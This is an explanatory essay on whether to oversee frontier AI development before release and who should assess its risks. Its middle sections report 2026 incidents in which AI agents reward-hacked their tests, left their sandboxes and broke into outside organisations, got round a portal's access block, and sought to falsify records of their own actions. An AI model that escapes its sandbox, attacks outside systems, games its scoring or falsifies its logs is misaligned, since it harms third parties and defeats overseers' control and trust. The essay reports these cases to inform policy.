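# Whether to oversee frontier AI research and development, and who should assess its risks

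## How frontier AI is developed, and where oversight can apply

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Only a few companies build them. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers.

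Most rules for these models take effect at release, when the developer makes a model available to anyone outside the company (often called "deployment" or "placing on the market" in laws), or later, when someone uses it for a particular purpose such as policing. By release, the developer has already trained and tested the model, and has often used it for its own projects. People disagree about whether rules should start earlier and cover research, training and use inside the company. They also disagree about whether the AI specialists who build and test the models are competent to judge the risks, or whether that takes a wider group that also includes biologists, security analysts, economists and others who understand what a model might damage.

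### From research idea to release

A new model starts with research, in which engineers test training methods and data mixtures and keep what works. They usually use small models, where failed experiments cost less. Outsiders see these experiments only if the company publishes them, and competition gives it good reason not to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, plans to move more of its research into highly restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets.

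Senior management then decides whether to start a full-size training run, because it ties up so many chips for so long. Few others know the start date, the budget or the safety conditions. Anthropic had planned to begin training its next model in November 2026 but moved the start to January to strengthen its safeguards first. The public knows this because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to write about it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur reports that Amodei described the delay as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it.

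Pre-training is the first stage of training. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and when its output is wrong the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This continues for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer that rents its chips can hardly hide the scale of the run from the company that owns them. But even the developer's own staff only partly know what the model will be able to do, although they save copies during the run and can test those before it ends.

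The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not trained for any particular task. Post-training makes it useful. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data. The teams that write the tasks and scoring rules know in detail what the developer has rewarded, but outsiders get, at best, a description in the system card, a document that developers publish about a model.

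Developers train a model, test it and train it again until the results satisfy them. Their own evaluators have the most access, while outside testers, if the company invites any, see only what it gives them access to. Neither group sees how the model will perform in ordinary work, and tests before release often overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

After that, and often well before any customer has access, the company's staff start using the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from release. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. The model may also be allowed to read the company's private code, change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers.

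The more important difference for oversight is how much evidence reaches outsiders. Once a model is released, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors write about it, whether or not the developer cooperates. When a company uses models only internally, a regulator learns which ones are running and what they are doing only if the company chooses to tell it or a law requires a report. Some laws have begun to cover internal use. California's requires summaries of it, and Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may cover models that never leave the company.

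Developers can release a model gradually or all at once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists staged release, restricted access and hosted access among the options. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can monitor its use and withdraw it, but loses both abilities if it publishes the weights, because others can then run copies that nobody can recall.

The model also changes after release. The developer updates it, and customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or connect it to other software that lets it plan and act. Any of these changes can add abilities that nobody has tested, and if the weights are public, there may be nobody able to notice.

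In practice, these stages overlap. A company may be selling one version of a model while its staff use a better one and its engineers train a third. The period before release is therefore long and includes quite different activities, so a law that applies before release has to specify which of them it covers.

### What a rule can attach to

Lawmakers can target AI rules in at least five ways. A rule on a use, such as policing, applies whichever model is used. A rule on a model applies to that model in all its uses, for instance by requiring tests before release. A rule on a company, known as entity-based regulation, covers the developer's conduct as a whole. New York's RAISE Act, for example, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A rule on a training run can apply before the model is finished. A rule on publication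 limits what a company or scientist may make public, such as research papers or model weights.

Lawmakers can also combine thresholds for model size and company finances. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework from Anthropic that would cover a company only if it trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

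"Very large" has to be defined by a number that is available before anyone has tested the model. Rules usually use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. A common threshold is 10^26 arithmetical operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 a second and reach 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

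A developer can estimate a model's total training computation before the run begins, and a university laboratory or small firm will normally fall far below the threshold, so it is a convenient first filter. But training computation is only a stand-in for danger. Better data or a better algorithm can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and the training total excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. As developers rely more on post-training and computation at the time of use, the threshold becomes a worse guide than it was when gains in ability came mostly from scale.

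Whatever the rule attaches to, oversight can restrict the developer a little or a lot. In rising order:

1. Disclosure: the developer must give certain facts to the government or the public.
2. Audit: an independent outsider checks the developer's claims or practices against a standard.
3. Supervision: officials keep the company under continuing watch, can demand information and use their discretion, as in banking.
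4. Licence: the developer may not go ahead until an authority gives permission.
5. Pause: the developer stops some part of the work for a time, by choice or under an order.

The ranking is rough, because a licence granted on receipt of a form restricts a company less than a supervisor who can halt a training run. Even disclosure can cover much of a company's internal work. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose reports on the capabilities of internally used models, how staff use them, their safeguards and who governs them. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

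### The 2023 argument for starting early

The modern debate starts with *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, and some worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. In a summary under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias towards the companies' interests and called the suspicion healthy.

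The white paper defined a frontier model as a highly capable model that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. It used the word "could" so that precautions would apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. The paper gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate.

The first is called the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or doing certain kinds of arithmetic, have seemed to appear suddenly, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Nobody can test for every possible skill, and users keep finding new ones after release. For example, they discovered that telling a model to think step by step made it better at solving problems. A model may also behave differently in testing than in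 use.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably make a model do what they intend. They train it to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get round the refusal. Harmful requests also often look innocent. A model uses the same skill to write a company newsletter as to write propaganda, and the developer may have no way to tell which one a user is requesting.

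Proliferation is also a concern. A frontier model is very expensive to train but cheap to run, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. Models spread when developers publish them, competitors reproduce them or thieves steal them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation should cover a model's whole life, including development. The three problems only partly support this conclusion. Unsafe deployment is by definition a problem of models in use. Unexpected capabilities are a reason for thorough tests, but a rule that takes effect at release can also require them. Much of the proliferation problem also begins with release. Theft is the clear exception, since a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist.

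The paper makes a more direct argument in its discussion of licences. A licence for release would work much like drug approval. The developer could not distribute a model widely until it had shown that the model meets the safety standards. According to the paper, this would probably not be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Someone might steal or leak the model first. Companies also try models out on paid online workers and use them internally before release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And some models might never be meant for wide release, because the developer wants to use them to produce other things to sell. A licence for development might therefore require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. It would also let the regulator find out earlier what was happening.

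They proposed licensing tentatively, and only for the highest-risk activities where other approaches looked inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also worried that hasty rules could lock in bad standards, strengthen the largest companies and burden research that makes AI safer. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed it as an open question whether a licensing regime was warranted or even feasible at the time.

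The white paper argued that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm over what people could manage without it. Assessing that can require expertise outside AI. An AI specialist can establish that a model gives correct instructions for making a weapon, but it takes someone who knows weapons to judge how easily a user could have found them elsewhere and whether he could have followed them. The white paper called for AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives to help set standards, but did not specify which academics.

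The evidence has changed since the white paper was published. The paper addressed dangers expected from the next generation of models; those in use at the time did not yet appear to have such severe capabilities. It suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, which perhaps no model had yet reached, and the main way to improve models was still to make them bigger. It gave a few lines to developers' internal use of their models. Developers have since disclosed incidents involving models under test, and they now use their models to help build the next ones.

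Some developers have also changed their position. Mathur reports that Amodei now proposes that companies assess the risks before they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and that regulators be able to block either step. This is close to the development licence that the white paper raised as a possibility. Amodei's support shows what one leading company says it would accept and would like its competitors to accept, but it is weaker evidence for the proposal than a demonstration that the risks before release are large enough to justify it.

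## How a model can cause harm before it is released

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short post from January 2025, disputes the idea that a model does little harm while it stays inside the company. Laws that apply only from release are based on that idea. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, included its own earlier work in the pre-release testing it now considered inadequate.

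Testing before sale suits cars, toys and medical devices, METR wrote, because the main risk is to the customer. A powerful model can also create externalities, which are costs to people who take no part in an activity and did not agree to it. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Possessing a powerful model, or using it inside the company, can seriously harm people outside the company.
2. Those people have not agreed to the risk, and if the developer works in secret they do not even know about it.
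3. Tests at release come too late to prevent earlier harm, and a model that the developer keeps to itself may never face them.
4. When an activity puts the public at serious risk without its consent, safeguards should start when the risk starts, and outsiders should be able to check them.
5. Therefore safeguards and outside scrutiny should start during development.

The fourth premise is implicit in METR's comparison with researchers of dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology, who must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work. Few people would reject the premise for those fields. The third premise is close to true by definition. Most of the dispute is therefore about the first. In January 2025, METR could describe how the harm might happen but had no incidents to cite.

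The conclusion also does not settle how strict oversight should be. METR asked for earlier tests, better security, monitoring inside the company, public disclosure of safety policies and protection for whistleblowers. It did not ask for licences, and it still thought tests at release were probably necessary.

### Theft, and why training is hard to undo

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. METR pointed out in a footnote that this makes training less reversible than release. A developer that finds a problem with a model it hosts can take it offline, which stops customers from doing further harm with it, and can tell its own staff to stop using it. But after the developer stops a training run, someone may still steal the weights for as long as it keeps them.

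In July 2026 a research model that OpenAI never planned to release took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access, according to an update that OpenAI (2026) added to its first public statement. Those steps make the model harder to steal, but it still exists. Deleting every copy would end the risk, but a developer will rarely want to delete something so expensive, and after an incident it needs the model to find out what went wrong.

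METR's comparison applies only to models the developer hosts, because publishing the weights is at least as irreversible as training. The danger from a stolen model may also fade as other developers catch up and publish equally capable models. Theft hurts the developer too, so it has a commercial reason to guard the weights, but it has less reason to pay for protection against what a thief might do to everyone else.

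There is no well-documented public case of anyone stealing the weights of an unreleased frontier model. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites the LLaMA leak, but that happened after a limited release. Tom's Hardware reported a closer case, in which unauthorised users gained access to the restricted model Claude Mythos after a chain of security failures at other companies. They were able to use the model, which is less serious than obtaining a copy of it.

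Developers treat theft as a real possibility. In April 2026 Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Misuse by insiders

METR's second worry was that employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. Staff can have access to helpful-only versions and to models that nobody outside the company has seen. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If a company keeps its best model to itself, a few people can do things that nobody else can, and the public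 has no say in how they use it.

No confirmed case of serious insider misuse has become public, but there has been at least one large gap in the protection against it. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, it did not run them on its contractors' 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited this gap.

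Anthropic lists dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" among the things it needs to prevent. Outsiders can hardly tell whether it succeeds, because the company holds the records of what its staff ask the models to do. Such misuse therefore remains hypothetical, though misuse by senior people would also be among the hardest kinds of harm to discover.

### Models that attacked outside systems

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR suggested that such a system might sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or win over human supporters, and that the danger could begin during training. In 2026 several models broke into the computers of outside organisations, but only to complete the tasks their developers had given them.

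The largest case began during training. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models for internal use only, according to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Copies of these models worked as agents that could take actions on a computer. They ran in isolated virtual machines called sandboxes. In many sandboxes, OpenAI did not allow agents to access the internet or contact each other. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software. By 26 May, an agent had reached the internet.

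One of OpenAI's teams saw signs of both in late May. But when heavy agent activity knocked out the service on 4 July, the people who responded did not understand why the notes mattered. They rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests.

Those tests measured how well models could break into software, and the models OpenAI tested lacked the safeguards that its customers' versions have. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck set up a new message board and began looking for ways to cheat. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined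 an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and access to the company's messaging platform.

Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but their written reasoning indicates that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found those answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the agents found their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

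Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI found that attempts to probe beyond the task had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced them. This suggests that the problem arose well before any test for release. But METR did not check OpenAI's analysis, because OpenAI had left the earlier training incidents out of the investigation. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs.

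Anthropic began to search its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had checked 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Each model had to find hidden information in a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

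Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model compromised a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

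The Medicare case began in June, when OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation that was not a hacking exercise. A statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance programme, blocked the agent's access to some information. The agent got around the block and obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

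Google's Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life. The report presents this as the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's January incident happened earlier.

The table compares these cases. The Medicare dates come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

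| Incident | Stage and model | Who was harmed | How and when it became known | Would a rule that applies only at release have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal cybersecurity test, after similar behaviour in training; mainly an unreleased research model, with some agents running the released GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face, holders of four accounts on other services, and OpenAI itself | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so the next day | No. The research model would never have come up for review, and the test did not use Sol's release safeguards |
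| Anthropic's first three cases, from April 2026 | Cybersecurity tests; Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Three organisations, and others that installed the malicious package | Anthropic found them in late July and disclosed them on 30 July | It could not have prevented them. A full review of test records before release might have exposed the first two |
| Anthropic's fourth case, January 2026 | Cybersecurity test; early version of Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations | Anthropic found it in August and disclosed it in September | Again, it might have exposed the case but not prevented it |
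| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Internal evaluation of research tasks; an agent without the usual public safeguards | Services Australia | OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September; the prime minister announced it on 24 September | No. The harm came from the company's own use of the agent |
| Google, May 2026 | Cybersecurity test; Gemini | Three companies | Press reports, by September | It could not have prevented it, because it would have covered the release and not the test |

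A release rule would not have prevented any of this. It might have revealed some of it, but only if it had made developers search their test records thoroughly, which Anthropic did not do until another company's incident prompted it to.

Release rules may increase this risk. If a law requires a developer to find out whether a model can hack, someone has to prompt it to try, often with its safeguards switched off. Unless the law also sets conditions for running the tests, more testing creates more chances for an accident. Government testers face this risk too. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI has described an incident with its own models at the same institute.

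METR's more alarming predictions have not come true in these cases. Anthropic found no attempt by a model to copy itself elsewhere or coordinate with other agents. The closest thing to evading oversight was at OpenAI, where agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small false entries in about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI has also reported misaligned actions by a model during ordinary internal use and built a monitor that can pause such a model's work.

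### Who finds out

Hugging Face noticed the break-in, but most of the other known victims did not notice theirs. Anthropic could immediately reach only two of its first three victims, and neither had detected anything. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

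OpenAI sent its warning to a public mailbox for security tips, and the agency's staff didn't find it for a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it was sent. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling those affected, but admitted that it should have told them much sooner. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.

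Developers also decide what counts as an incident. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had classed the episode as misalignment, not a security incident, according to SiliconANGLE. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation and deployment.

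An outsider could not make up for this by searching independently. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, and OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its own review. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they come disproportionately from companies that searched and published what they found. A company may have no incidents to report because its models are safer or because it has not looked.

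Requiring developers to report incidents would reduce that uncertainty. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome such a rule, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals in the US Congress in December.

### Were these just faulty tests?

In July, Anthropic at first described its cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the model in a test. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they had acted accordingly. On this view, the remedy is to make sure that the test is really offline, and AI law has no special problem to solve.

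Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 pieces of the original evidence without the preceding history, those copies were much more likely to judge that the evidence came from a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how well such simulations predict real behaviour.

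It also still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. The escape from OpenAI's sandbox was harder to prevent, because the agents used flaws that nobody had known about. But OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring software on those tests, and it estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

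So the objection is largely right about the remedy. Better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented most of the known harm. But they would have had to be in place during training and testing, and a law that required them would be a law about development. The objection therefore does more to show what such a law should contain than to show that it is unnecessary. (The security rules and safety cases that followed the incidents are a separate matter.)

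The objection also doesn't account well for the Medicare case. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way unless someone has told them to carry out a cyberattack, but OpenAI's agent was looking up health statistics.

Computer-crime law may not cover the rest, because such offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and the companies say that nobody told the agents to attack these targets. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, but its government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether the law was fit for such cases, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Even where the law applies, prosecution comes only after the damage has been done and discovered.

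### How much the incidents prove

The harm so far has been modest. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". Ordinary data breaches have been far worse. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several, including one at the insurer Medibank that compromised the data of about 9.7 million current and former customers.

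The harm was modest because the agents were pursuing a test score, and most of what they could have stolen or damaged would not have helped them get it. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop them. By the time OpenAI staff began shutting down the tests on 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last one.

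That is a prediction about more capable models, and some of the best evidence for it comes from simulations. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks open to reward hacking. To satisfy a grader in simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and gave advice on making biological weapons. None of Anthropic's publicly available models went as far in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment makes it plausible that faults in training could lead to much worse behaviour, but also suggests a careful developer can reduce the risk.

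Real incidents at more than one company establish a weak form of METR's first premise, that models under development can harm outsiders. Justifying the most restrictive kinds of oversight would require showing that the harm is likely to be catastrophic, and these incidents do not establish that.

Some of the models were already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol agents, for example, reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private test data into a public dataset. It is therefore debatable how much we can learn from these cases about the period before release.

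The unreleased research model did most of the damage, but Sol, which had already been released, also took part. OpenAI was running Sol internally with fewer safeguards than customers get. When OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in these tests, it found that the instructions and software ChatGPT normally uses could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The same model can therefore be much more dangerous inside the company than outside it. A rule that covered only unreleased models would not have applied to what Sol did. To cover such cases, a rule would have to apply to a developer's internal use of any frontier model, released or not.

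## AI systems that help build their successors

The break-ins of 2026 show what a model can do to outsiders while its developer is still working on it. Another argument for early oversight concerns later models. Developers now use AI for much of the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems, a practice known as automated AI research. If AI systems improve this process, and their successors improve it further, the result is a loop called recursive self-improvement.

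AI systems help build their successors inside the company, where staff can use a better model for research long before customers see it. By the time a rule on releasing models applies, the company has already decided how fast to go and how much of the work its staff still understand.

Whether AI research is speeding up and whether people still understand it are separate questions that need separate evidence. Research could speed up a great deal while people still checked all of it, and people could lose track of it even if it didn't speed up, because AI writes more than they can read.

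### The feedback model

Economists have long studied how much extra research it takes to keep a technology improving, in fields from farming to computer chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of equation to AI in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. By an intelligence explosion they mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less. In a simplified form, the equation is:

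growth rate of S = c × E ÷ S^(1/r)

S is the quality of a system's software, which includes its algorithms, data and code but not its chips. E is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant. More effort makes S grow faster, but a higher S makes further growth harder because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The returns to research, r, measure how severe this effect is. If effort doubles, quality can double r times before growth falls back to its old rate.

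While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI systems did all of it on a fixed stock of chips, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, so E would rise in proportion to S. Substituting S for E gives a growth rate proportional to S^(1 − 1/r).

Suppose the first doubling of S takes 12 months. If r is 2, the exponent is 1/2, and each doubling makes growth about 1.41 times faster. The second doubling then takes 8.5 months and the third takes 6. If r is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and each doubling halves the growth rate.

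| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time until S is 16 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 31 months |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| r = 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 15 years |

Full automation of research does not guarantee an explosion. AI does all the research in every row of the table, but no explosion follows in the bottom row, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows. The mathematician I. J. Good, however, thought in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

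The trend in the top row cannot continue forever either. The doubling time shrinks so quickly that the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. Long before that point, r would have to fall below 1 as the software approached physical limits.

Chan, Winter and colleagues take their estimates of r from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, which covers three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration, but the ranges around them are wide, and two of the three include values below 1. Using the averages and assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months, Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

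That calculation uses a fuller equation, in which doubling the research effort need not double the speed. Their estimates imply that doubling the effort multiplies the speed by about 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the effort only doubled the speed, and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

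### What the equation leaves out

The most important omission is compute, the computing power that researchers need for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments used most of the rest. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. But chips used this way would not be available for experiments.

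Whether this would stop the loop depends on how large the experiments have to be. If they must grow in step with the biggest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. If small experiments predict well enough what will work at full size, chips may not be the obstacle. Chan, Winter and colleagues think nobody has the data to settle this.

The same problem affects the estimates of r. They come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips while improving their software, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

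Extra researchers also cannot always shorten the time research takes. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, but the equation allows doublings within weeks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model that includes a delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive.

AI may also help with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that uses computing power for two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the computing power, cutting one's use to zero doubles efficiency, and progress then stops until someone improves the other. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, argues more broadly that as a company adds AI agents and chips, more of their work is repeated or wasted, so progress should look closer to a straight line than to an exponential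 curve.

The equation also omits the revenue from better AI, which would strengthen the loop by paying for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this effect in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors is enough for runaway growth within six years. But they call the simulation simple, and it assumes full automation of software research, which is still in doubt.

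### How strong the loop is now

AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By Anthropic's own rating, the share of its research and development that AI "leads" rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the definition of "leads", which is that AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. AI can therefore "lead" a task without working alone or choosing what to study.

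The share of research work that AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only a third faster.

Reported productivity gains from AI vary. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, and Anthropic's researchers estimated theirs at about 4 times. Both figures are self-reported, and an influential 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. OpenAI appears to find AI useful, since the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Yet its GPT-6 Astra model still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

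Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to turn such figures into a measure of the loop. They ask whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no people or chips. This happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
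- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate the third number at about 6.5. The second number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

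Their rough estimate of the real figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. If those 16 points produced the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported, each point multiplied productivity by about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make 9% too high. But 9% is also an average, and the latest points have probably added more than the earlier ones.

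The result is very sensitive to the first number. If it were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would drop to about 8%, and a figure of 9% would exceed it. This is a reason to put little confidence in the gap between 9% and 15%, but it does not show that acceleration has begun, because the two studies define research inputs differently. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

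Outsiders have also questioned Anthropic's account of the loop. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, on shortages of data and compute. It also quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw some marketing in Anthropic's account as well as a lot of sincere belief.

Interviews show a similar split. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Interviewees at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff have seen progress first-hand, but their companies also depend on investors and attract people who already believe AI research can be automated.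 The sample was not random, and the interviews took place before most of the automation described above.

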